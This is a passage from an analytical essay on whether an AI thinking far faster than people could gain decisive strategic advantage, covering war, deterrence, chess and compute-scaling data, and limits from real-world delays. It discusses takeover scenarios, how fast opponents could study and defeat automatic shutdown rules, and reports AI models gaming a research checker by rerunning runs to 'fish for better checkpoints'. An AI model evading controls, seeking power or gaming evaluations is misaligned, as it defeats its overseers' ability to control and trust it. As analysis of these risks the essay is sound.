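Even if a human-level mind has a limit on insight that speed cannot overcome, its human rivals have that limit too. Vinge's example compares a fast dog with a human, but a speed superintelligence facing a human government is more like a fast dog among ordinary dogs. The fast dog might never play chess, but it could still beat the others at whatever dogs compete over.

Hutter says that speed would matter more if intelligence had an upper bound, because minds that reached it could differ only in their speed and in the information they have. He doubts that people are anywhere near such a bound, but says he can't rule it out.

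The dog argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a fast mind would use its time to build a better one, since building a better mind may take the insight that the fast mind lacks. It is much weaker against the argument from preparation, which requires only plans of ordinary human quality, and it has almost no force against the argument that people would hand over decisions to avoid waiting.

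### Errors that build up before anyone corrects them

A fast mind with human judgment would also have human biases, and it would do a lot of thinking between outside corrections. Suppose a researcher makes one important decision a day, each building on the last, and 1% of them are wrong in a way the researcher doesn't notice. An outsider reviews the work once a week. After seven decisions, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁷, or 93%. At 50 times human speed, the mind makes 350 decisions between weekly reviews, and the chance falls to 3%.

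The fast mind makes no more errors per decision than the slow one, but it has more time to build on them. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly raises the same worry about AI in general, which can do things at greater volume and speed than ever before, making its scale a risk as well as an advantage.

The mind can use some of its extra time to check its own work. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch told the economist Tyler Cowen that error correction is "the whole point" of human thought. If the mind in this example catches nine out of ten of its errors, the chance that all 350 decisions are sound rises from 3% to 70%. Arithmetic slips are easy to catch this way, but biases are harder, because a person who is overconfident about a plan will tend to be overconfident when reviewing it. The usual remedy is to ask somebody who thinks differently, but everyone who thinks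 differently from the fast mind also thinks more slowly, so it would have to wait for their answers.

How much this matters depends on whether the mind acts between reviews. If it has only been planning, it can discard a bad week's work and lose only that week. If it has been signing contracts or moving troops, its errors have already affected the world. A prudent mind would wait for outside advice before any large step, but it would then be acting at close to human speed. Vinge's prisoner has time to wait, but a mind in a race with other machines might not.

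### Opponents who hold out

The second sceptical view is that a fast mind might think of things its rivals haven't, but that this wouldn't be enough to beat them. Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues this about war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Weisiger asks what a country would gain by being the first to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and finds limits to both better decisions and faster ones.

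Clever opponents make themselves hard to predict, and greater intelligence can only partly overcome this. Suppose an attacker can come through either of two mountain passes, and the defender has one reserve force, which can hold either pass but not both. If the defender tosses a coin to decide where to send it, the attacker gets through half the time, whether it has thought for an hour or a century. A campaign that had to win five such gambles in a row would have a 1 in 32 chance of success. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the French and British generals had understood sooner and diverted their forces to the Ardennes, they might have encircled the German army. An ideal planner might have found the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

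This argument works better against a brilliant opponent than against a fast one. A coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker can't see the result. If an attacker can see the reserve leave and redirect its troops before the reserve gets back, the attacker doesn't need to guess.

Weisiger grants that an AI fighting at superhuman speed could do things people can't, such as overwhelming a local defence with swarms of drones. But the war in Ukraine suggests that such advantages don't last. As drones became more important, both sides invested in jamming systems and plain netting to stop them. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other side, and firepower is now so heavy that no equipment survives for long on the battlefield. An army that depended on AI would need constant replacements, so the rate of resupply would limit what it could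 do with the AI's speed.

However, the two sides in Ukraine think equally fast. The war is evidence that armies keep finding countermeasures to new weapons, but not that they would find them in time against a mind that could design the next weapon in an afternoon. The slower side's main protection is that both sides have to wait for factories to build their weapons.

Rivals also have the easier job, because they only need to prevent a takeover. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, argues that building a countermeasure usually takes less time than achieving domination, and that a lead has to last long enough for its holder to use it. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. The bomb did not give it control of the world, and the Soviet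 Union had its own four years later.

Nuclear weapons are also the best reason to think that a slower country could hold out. Weisiger argues that they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single one getting through could do intolerable harm. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 warheads, independently of the rest, would still have a 63% chance of missing at least one. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers taking such a risk. That reasoning applies to a fast mind serving a government. A mind acting for itself might care less about losing cities, although it would presumably care about the power stations that kept it running. Deterrence also protects only a country's core interests, as Weisiger acknowledges, and most countries have no nuclear weapons.

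Finally, an army can win a war and still fail to achieve its political aims. The United States had the military strength it needed in Afghanistan and Iraq, Weisiger writes, but it could not impose the form of government it wanted. More thinking time would not necessarily have helped, because no message, however well worded, will persuade people to act against their core interests. If people came to suspect that any message favouring the occupier was machine-made propaganda, they might resist more. Such resistance is a serious obstacle for a conqueror that needs the population to work, pay taxes and keep the peace, but it would matter less to one that had machines to do the work and wanted only the territory.

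Weisiger still argues that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that don't, citing the Iraq War as a lesson in what happens to forces unprepared for modern battle. The gains against an advanced army without general AI would be real but smaller, partly because narrower systems already provide much of the benefit of speed.

### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument that rivals could catch up. They think it is misleading to compare an AI with an unaided person. Modern people differ very little from their distant ancestors in biology, and owe nearly all their power to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as one more tool, so they compare an AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI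 is more intelligent than those people.

They say speed is an important human limitation but irrelevant in most areas, because most work doesn't require fast reactions or high-speed sequential calculation. When work does require these, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think chance limits performance at both tasks and people have nearly reached that limit. If they are right about persuasion, Vinge's prisoner gains little from its years of preparation unless its advice is in its captors' interest.

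The reactor shows how slow people can govern a fast process. Engineers decide in advance which readings should trigger a shutdown, and the machinery then applies the rule faster than any operator could. This works because the physics of a reactor is known and no one is working to defeat the rule. A fast opponent would study the rule and look for a situation it didn't cover. The defenders would then have to revise it at human speed, unless they left the revising to a machine too.

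In chess, the fast part of the task can't be separated from the rest. In 1993, Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, hoping they would play better together than either could alone. Three decades later, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They believe few real-world tasks are like chess in this respect. Their argument depends heavily on that belief, because in any task that is like chess, people with tools can keep up only by letting the tools decide.

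### What matching requires

To match a fast mind, a rival needs access to a similar system, time to adopt it, and the willingness to delegate decisions to it.

Deutsch's remark that we can use the same technology assumes that its owner will sell it or that somebody else can build it. The rival's system must also be about as fast. If the leader's runs at 1,000 times human speed and the rival's at 50, the leader still thinks 20 times as fast. Wu expects rivals to catch up, because scientific knowledge circulates widely and organisations leak. Some rivals may be working in secret, in which case the leader can't act against them.

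Adopting a system may take longer than getting access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread through the economy, and they expect AI to do the same. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many opportunities to intervene. Slow adoption is reassuring if it holds everyone back equally, but much less so if one organisation has built itself around its fast mind while the others are still rewriting their procedures. Suppose a rival gets access six months after the leader and then takes two years to put the system to use. At 50 times human speed, the leader's fast mind would have 125 subjective years to exploit that two-and-a-half-year gap.

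Matching a rival's willingness to delegate to AI can mean giving up careful human review. If a military headquarters' staff take ten hours to draft an order and the commander takes an hour to check it, an assistant working at 50 times human speed cuts the drafting to 12 minutes and the whole process from 11 hours to 72 minutes. An enemy that has the same assistant but skips the check issues its order in 12 minutes, six times as fast. The commander can nearly close the gap by cutting the check to five minutes, but nobody can properly review ten hours of staff work in that time.

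An institution might therefore keep pace with a fast mind but lose control over its own decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that if a person has to approve every action, the approval usually becomes a formality, or a less safe competitor without it wins. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of a company's big decisions. The poster wonders whether "normal" is the right word for that. Those executives would be in much the same position as Aguirre's slow executive, but by choice. Enhancing people's brains may not avoid the problem either. Hutter expects that artificial additions to a brain would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological part was superfluous.

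Narayanan and Kapoor reply that approving every action is only one form of control, and an extreme one. People can audit a system before they use it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, restrict what it has access to, and fit it with circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. These measures let people control a faster system by deciding in advance and intervening rarely, and a company facing ordinary competition could probably use them and stay competitive. In a war, an automatic stop is also a weakness, because an enemy that learns what triggers it can set it off. Even a pause that works as intended gives time to any rival that doesn't pause. Two rivals who agreed to keep the same pauses could both avoid that disadvantage, provided each could check that the other was keeping them.

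## Whether more thinking time can make up for worse judgment

A mind that thinks 50 times as fast as its rival can work through 50 plans while the rival works through one. If the rival has better judgment, each of the fast mind's plans is less likely to be good than the rival's. The extra plans make up for this only if some of them are good and the fast mind can tell which.

### Repeated attempts and the checker

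The formula for an insight sought year after year also covers repeated attempts at a problem. With k independent attempts, each right with probability p, and a perfect checker to pick out any right answer, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 87%. A mind with time for all 100 would then be more likely to succeed than a rival that is right 80% of the time but has time for only one attempt. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, as with Vinge's dog, extra attempts don't help.

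Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The checker accepts the 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so only 20 of the 69 accepted answers, or 29%, are right. More attempts add accepted answers in the same ratio of 20 right to 49 wrong, so the percentage doesn't improve.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general rule. Let the checker accept a fraction t of right answers and f of wrong ones. Each attempt then yields an accepted right answer with probability a = tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the mind picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of success is

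(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. It approaches one as attempts accumulate, so the chance of success can't exceed a/s. In the example, the chance of success rises from 2% with one attempt to 15% with ten and 29% with a hundred, and it would still be 29% with a million. Extra speed can't raise this ceiling, but halving the checker's error rate to 2.5% would raise it to 45%.

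Real attempts are also less varied than the formula assumes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from a set of competition mathematics in one attempt 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar reports a measured figure of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With far more attempts, it produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems. But when a majority vote among its answers decided which to submit, accuracy stayed near 43%, because the vote often failed to select the right answer even when the model had produced it.

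AI agents that could vary their attempts don't always do so. The research group Epoch AI let agents practise a strategy card game in which the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. The agents could use 80% of their runs for learning, but they tried few of the 32 broad types of deck.

A fast mind could use its extra time to check each answer repeatedly, which works well if the checker's mistakes are random. If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing each time, a majority vote over many readings rejects nearly all of them. But suppose one wrong answer in twelve is plausible enough to pass 60% of readings, and the others always fail. A single reading still lets through 5% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many readings lets through all the plausible ones, which are 8.3% of wrong answers. The chance that an accepted answer is right then drops from 29% to 20%.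 Iyengar found this pattern on one mathematics benchmark, where a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. On a set of science questions, repeated judging did not have this effect.

Wrong answers may also do harm. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs, accepted those that passed a limited set of tests, and then ran much fuller tests. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the limited tests but fail the fuller ones. As a result, some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues deducted points for accepted programs that were wrong, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are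 more likely to be wrong.

A strategist should likewise be suspicious of the first plan that looks good after 200 that didn't. If a checker's approval is right 29% of the time, acting on it is worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least about two and a half times the loss from failure.

### Thinking time in chess

Chess provides the clearest measurements of how much extra thinking time improves performance. Elo ratings predict players' results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. In 2021 the chess site rebel13.nl played 11 chess programs against copies of themselves that had twice as long per move. The table shows how many rating points four of the programs gained from each doubling.

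| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Gains mostly shrink as thinking time grows, and the strongest program gains least. Stockfish 11 is about 200 points behind Stockfish 14 and gains 243 from three doublings of its thinking time, so eight times the thinking time should roughly close the gap. Fruit is 1,000 points behind, and even if it kept gaining 118 points per doubling, it would need about 360 times the thinking time to catch up. Both estimates are probably too low, since a program's gains against a copy of itself tend to overstate its gains against other programs.

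*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) allows a closer comparison of speed with judgment. Braun trained a chess-playing neural network and then a second one, 13.4 times smaller, to imitate it. Each network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses its suggestions to look ahead. The number of searches per move measures thinking time. The larger network's rating rose from 2,456 at 100 searches to 2,925 at 1,000, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000. Successive tenfold increases therefore added 469, 189 and 137 points. The smaller network reached 2,697 at 10,000 searches and 2,873 at 100,000.

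These ratings come from matches against Stockfish, but they imply how the two networks would do against each other. In the next table, the smaller network gets 100,000 searches per move and the larger one gets progressively fewer.

| Searches by larger network | Smaller network's advantage in searches | Smaller network's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 times | 20% |
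| 1,000 | 100 times | 43% |
| 100 | 1,000 times | 92% |

The two networks would break even if the smaller one had about 130 times as many searches. With 50 times as many, it would score about 35%. So more thinking time can make up for worse judgment in chess, but it takes much more time.

The amount of extra search needed to make up for worse judgment also depends on how much time the larger network has. If the smaller network has 10,000 searches and the larger one 100, the smaller network again has 100 times as many, but its expected score is now 80%. Early searches improve play far more than later ones, and the larger network has not had time to do many of them. A speed advantage should therefore be most valuable when a deadline leaves the slower side with hardly any time to think.

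Fog of War chess is a little closer to real strategy than ordinary chess, because players see only part of the board. In tests reported in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), *Obscuro*, a program that plays the game at a superhuman level, scored 56.4% against a copy of itself when it had an eighth of a second per move and the copy had a sixteenth. When it had 16 seconds and the copy had eight, it scored 52.3%. Doubling its thinking time therefore raised its rating by about 45 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

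Earlier estimates show broadly the same pattern, in which players multiply their effort to gain a limited number of points. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that searching ahead by one more move by one side was worth about 200 points, and each extra move multiplies the number of positions to examine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and associates ten times the computing power with 242 more points. That figure overstates the effect of speed alone, because the programs improved as well as the machines.

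Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra search makes up for less training in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A network with a tenth as much training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well. Jones tested searches of up to 512 positions, which allows only about two 15-fold increases, and each network's gains levelled off as it searched more. Hutter expected gains to level off like this in realistic settings.

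In Hex, a player with twice as much training compute won about two games in three. Jones points out that these are also the odds in a simple lottery where each side draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with 50 times as many draws would win the lottery 98% of the time. But in the lottery, each side can identify its best draw without error, since anyone can see which number is highest.

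Chess and Hex also have exact rules, so a player knows what position will follow a move, while a diplomat has to guess the reply to an offer. Human players may gain less from extra time than programs do for another reason. According to its title, a study of 12.5 million online games described by the chess site Lichess found that time spent thinking "reflects the value of computation". If people already think longest where it helps most, a speed-up mainly adds time where it helps less.

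### Language models given longer to think

Researchers have run similar tests on language models by varying test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on a problem while answering it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that produces text faster can do more reasoning in the same clock time. How much the extra reasoning helps depends on the task and on how the model searches for answers and checks them.

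*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) sorted 1,000 questions by how often a model solved them, then gave the model 15 to 20 times as much compute. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones, and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. Accuracy on the hard questions more than doubled, but the model still got most of them wrong. If every hard question had been equally hard for the model, with an 8.4% chance of success per attempt, then 15 to 20 independent attempts with a perfect checker would have raised accuracy to between 73% and 83%.

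The required speed-up can become very large as problems get longer. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked five models from one family to add up lists of numbers. Each model's chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. For the smallest model, it fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 26 numbers added to the list. For the largest, which has 47 times as many parameters, the same drop took 364 numbers.

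If we treat these as plain exponentials that start at 100%, the smallest model adds 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. A hundred independent attempts with a perfect checker would raise the smallest model's success rate to 90%, higher than the largest model's rate on one attempt. But with 500 numbers, the largest model still succeeds about 25% of the time, and the smallest would need about 50 million attempts to match it, so a million-fold speed-up would not be enough.

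Laber and colleagues also found no clear sign that larger models used fewer words to reach a right answer. On these tasks, then, better models could complete a longer calculation without a mistake that ruined the answer, so their advantage was not just speed.

A mind needs much less speed to make up for worse judgment if it can check its work along the way. If a plan has ten steps, and the mind gets each step right half the time but can test only the finished plan, it will need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. If it can check each step before going on, it will need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. A mind with a speed-up factor of 50 can easily manage the second method but would struggle with the first. A good intermediate test can therefore help more than a large increase in speed.

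Smaller models can beat larger ones in favourable conditions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) used learned checkers to score each step of a solution and trained models to revise their answers. Extra test-time compute let a smaller model outperform one 14 times larger on mathematics problems that the smaller model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, they found that extra compute helped very little and that more training was a better use of resources.

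*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to models that answer questions about images. Small models gained most from extra compute and sometimes overtook larger ones. But results got worse with extra compute on tests of pure perception, where the hard part was seeing what was in the picture. An intelligence analyst who misidentifies an object in a blurred satellite photograph may have the same trouble, since reasoning about it for longer can make the mistaken conclusion more elaborate.

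The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) predicts that small models with more thinking time will do best on hard problems with verifiable answers, and that better models will do better on ambiguous or open-ended ones. A better model may also gain more from each extra hour, it adds, because its attempts are more varied and it assesses them more accurately. If so, a fast mind with poor judgment is less likely to find a good plan in each hour of thinking, and less likely to recognize one.

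### Research without an answer key

Designing a new method resembles strategy more than solving a set problem does, because nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for training language models. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

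Both models also used repeated attempts to defeat the checker. They reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone with enough time can do this. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average and the best of 100 about 2.5, even though the method hasn't changed. A fast mind that selects plans by a noisy score can likewise mistake luck for a better plan.

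Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human method still fell short of it. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The test is weaker evidence against speed than it may seem. The human method was already known to be good enough to publish, and a typical researcher starting from scratch with the same resources might also have failed. Much of the budget went on training runs, which faster thinking would not shorten. Epoch also did not report how the results changed when the same model had ten or a hundred times as long to think.

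*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), similarly reports that on MLS-Bench, a set of 140 research tasks in 12 fields, models can raise their scores through extensive trial and error but find it much harder to propose a better method.

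In 2024 the evaluation group METR published RE-Bench, which gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering problems under several time limits. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the people. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The agents' speed gave them the advantage when time was short, but people made better use of additional time.

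Those agents are long out of date. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that AI systems in 2024 had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. At the same success rate, the task length rose to six hours in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026. The point at which people overtake machines has presumably moved much later. But the increase came from new models, so we can't attribute it to longer thinking by the old ones.

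These measurements also depend on what the checker counts as success. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for that model was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) did not regard any of its figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities.

### What mathematics adds

AI has had more success with unsolved problems in mathematics than in any other field. During 2026, AI systems settled many well-known open questions, some of them decades old. Mathematics also has the best checker of any field. A proof-checking program tests every step of a formal proof and accepts no false proofs, so f is zero and the ceiling a/s is one. If a mind can find a proof at all, more attempts will eventually produce it. The results are strong evidence against the idea that machine reasoning can only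 recombine what people already know, but they don't show how much of the success came from speed.

One reason is that the models got better. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of this benchmark in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88%. Epoch AI tested both in the same set-up at their highest thinking settings, so the difference came mainly from the model. A mind with the earlier model's judgment and more speed might have narrowed the gap, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much.

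The two causes are hard to separate, even in principle, because repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If the older model had a 10% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, it would also have solved 88% of them with 20 independent attempts at each and a perfect checker. Someone who saw only the finished proofs couldn't tell a gifted mathematician from a mediocre one with twenty times as many tries. To separate the causes, we would need to know how many attempts each proof took, how many copies of the model worked on it, and what human mathematicians would have done in the same number of hours.

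### Which strategic tasks have a good checker

A fast mind should gain most where it can test its ideas privately and with few resources. The table applies this idea to tasks that might matter in a contest for power.

| Task | How the mind can check an answer in advance | How well extra thinking can replace judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a code | See whether the message becomes readable | Well, unless there are too many possible keys |
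| Finding a flaw in software | Try the attack on a private copy | Well, if the copy matches the target |
| Scheduling supplies | Add up known distances and loads | Well, until the schedule is close to the best possible |
| Designing a weapon | Simulate it, then build and test one | Partly, because simulations leave things out |
| Predicting a rival's decision | Compare with past behaviour | Poorly, because the rival may act differently |
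| Keeping an ally loyal | Ask people who know the ally | Poorly, because a mistake shows up only later |
| Building a better mind that shares one's goals | Test its behaviour before release | Poorly, if it behaves differently once released |

Being able to check answers perfectly is of little use if good answers are too rare. A mind that is a million times faster can try a million times as many keys, but making the key 20 bits longer cancels that advantage, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Breaking a modern code takes an insight into its mathematics, and for finding that insight, the chance p that an attempt succeeds matters more than the speed-up.

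Most plans for gaining power mix both kinds of task. Suppose an invasion needs its supplies to arrive, which is 90% likely, and an ally to stay loyal, which is 60% likely. If the two are independent, the plan has a 54% chance of success. Even if further thought made the supplies certain to arrive, that chance would rise only to 60%, and the mind has no good way to test its beliefs about the ally.

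A fast mind could try to test its plan by simulating the ally or the rival in detail. But it would build the simulation with the same judgment that produced the plan, so a mistaken belief about the rival would probably appear in both. The plan would then pass every simulated test but fail against the real person.

A better use of the time is to look for plans that don't depend on a precise forecast. A negotiator may not know which of five replies to expect, but can look for an offer that works out acceptably after all five. Checking an offer against each reply takes a lot of work but relatively little insight, so it suits a fast mind. The offer can still fail if the rival thinks of a sixth reply that the negotiator didn't foresee. The argument from preparation therefore partly holds, because extra time should make a mind much harder to surprise within the range of events it can imagine, even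 if it gets no better at predicting which of them will happen.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published test cleanly compares speed with judgment on strategic tasks that have no good way to check answers. Such a test would use two unchanging AI models, one with clearly better judgment when both have equal thinking time. The weaker model would do 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much thinking as the stronger one before the same deadline. With the same information and tools, both would negotiate with people, play war games against expert teams and forecast events that hadn't happened yet, without seeing their scores as they worked. The test would measure how much faster the weaker model must think to match the stronger one, if any speed-up is enough.

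The hardware for part of this already exists. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI plans to run GPT-5.6 Sol on special chips at 750 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. Researchers could run the same model more slowly on other chips and hold everything else fixed, though that is hard to do. OpenAI raised the model's score on a set of puzzle games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings, one of which let it keep its earlier reasoning. The same changes cut the amount of text it produced by a factor of six. A careless experimenter could mistake the effect of such changes for an effect of speed.

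Experimenters should also give human teams a day, a week and ten weeks to work on the same decisions, because a speed superintelligence has human judgment and today's models may respond differently to extra time. They would need about 200 independent games to detect with reasonable reliability that one side wins 60% of the time rather than half. Running that many games with expert human teams would be expensive.

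If the fast, weaker side needed only 10 or 50 times the speed to match the slower side on these tasks, even a modest speed advantage would be a serious strategic threat. If it needed 1,000 times the speed, the threat would depend on whether anyone could build a mind that fast. If its results levelled off below the slower side's, more speed would not help, and it would need a better way to judge its plans.

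## How much of a plan waits on the outside world

Even a flawless plan takes time to carry out, and much of that time may not depend on how fast the planner thinks. Cells take time to divide, ships take weeks to cross an ocean, and some committees meet only once a month. Many sceptics about the value of speed think delays like these would limit how quickly any plan could be carried out, whoever drew it up.

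Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave an early statement of this view in "Thinkism", an essay on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a story about the first days of a machine cleverer than any person. Within hours, it works out how to design artificial proteins and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced technology. Kelly said such stories rest on "thinkism", his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He found it in an essay which said that even humans could probably overcome the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. That claim is about speed rather than brilliance, so his criticism applies directly to a speed superintelligence.

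Kelly replied that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which run at their normal speed. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science and objected only to the idea that discoveries would come instantly.

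One step of the story has since partly come true. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins from their chemical sequences. Finding the shape of a single protein had often taken a laboratory months or years. Computation could replace new experiments because AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A fast mind should do well wherever a similar store of data exists and no one has had time to study it fully.

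Persuasion can shorten delays that depend on people's approval, but not biological ones, such as the time it takes for vaccine trial volunteers' immune systems to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine as an example of a delay in approval. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A fast mind would have had to wait for that meeting too, unless it had persuaded someone a year earlier to shorten the notice period.

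### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same reasoning applies to a plan that consists partly of thinking and partly of waiting. Let p be the share of the original time spent thinking and s the speed-up factor. The whole project then finishes sooner by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting. A mind at 50 times human speed does the thinking in 1.2 days, so it finishes the project in 41.2 days, about 2.4 times as fast. Even a faster mind would still have to wait 40 days, so the speedup can never exceed 2.5 times. The table shows the speedup for projects with different shares of thinking.

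| Share of time spent thinking | Gain at 50 times human speed | Gain at 1,000 times | Gain at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 48 | 500 | 999 |

Very high speeds help much only in projects that are almost all thought. In the 100-day project, going from 50 times human speed to a million times saves just over a day. Halving the waiting time, from 40 days to 20, would save 20 days and nearly double the overall speedup.

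A 2.4-fold speedup could still matter a great deal in a contest. If both sides ran such projects one after another, the fast side would finish nearly nine a year and the slow side fewer than four. An army that designed and tested a new weapon every six weeks would be a formidable enemy for one that needed more than three months, though the faster army would still face the resupply limit that Weisiger describes.

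But a rival can remove most of that advantage without thinking as fast as the leader. At only five times human speed, it would do the 60 days of thinking in 12 and finish the project in 52. The leader thinks ten times as fast as this rival but completes the project only about 1.3 times as fast. When waiting takes up much of a plan, the first modest speed-up brings most of the benefit, and a large lead in speed beyond that adds little.

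While it waits, the mind can prepare for each likely test result, as it would between an opponent's moves. It could also run other projects if it has the people and equipment. The formula covers only the time one project takes.

### A search where every test takes time

Hendrik Luuk, a computational scientist at the drug company Pfizer, simulated this kind of limit in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A simulated researcher has 100 hypotheses that might be useful and, in the harder scenarios, 900 useless ones. It can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. At each step it chooses one to test, and every test in a scenario normally takes the same time, whether it succeeds or fails.

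The researchers differ in their skill at choosing, which Luuk calls β. With probability β, a researcher picks the most valuable hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance that its next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r.

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. When 5% of hypotheses are productive, the two researchers' chances of success are 14.5% and 90.5%, a ratio of 6.2. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards its limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. In the simulations, where the mix of hypotheses changes as a researcher uses them up, the better chooser finished 8.6 times faster in a digital setting and 8.9 times faster in a physical one. When most of the knowledge was already in place and there were no duds, it finished only 1.8 times faster, because even random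 choices did fairly well.

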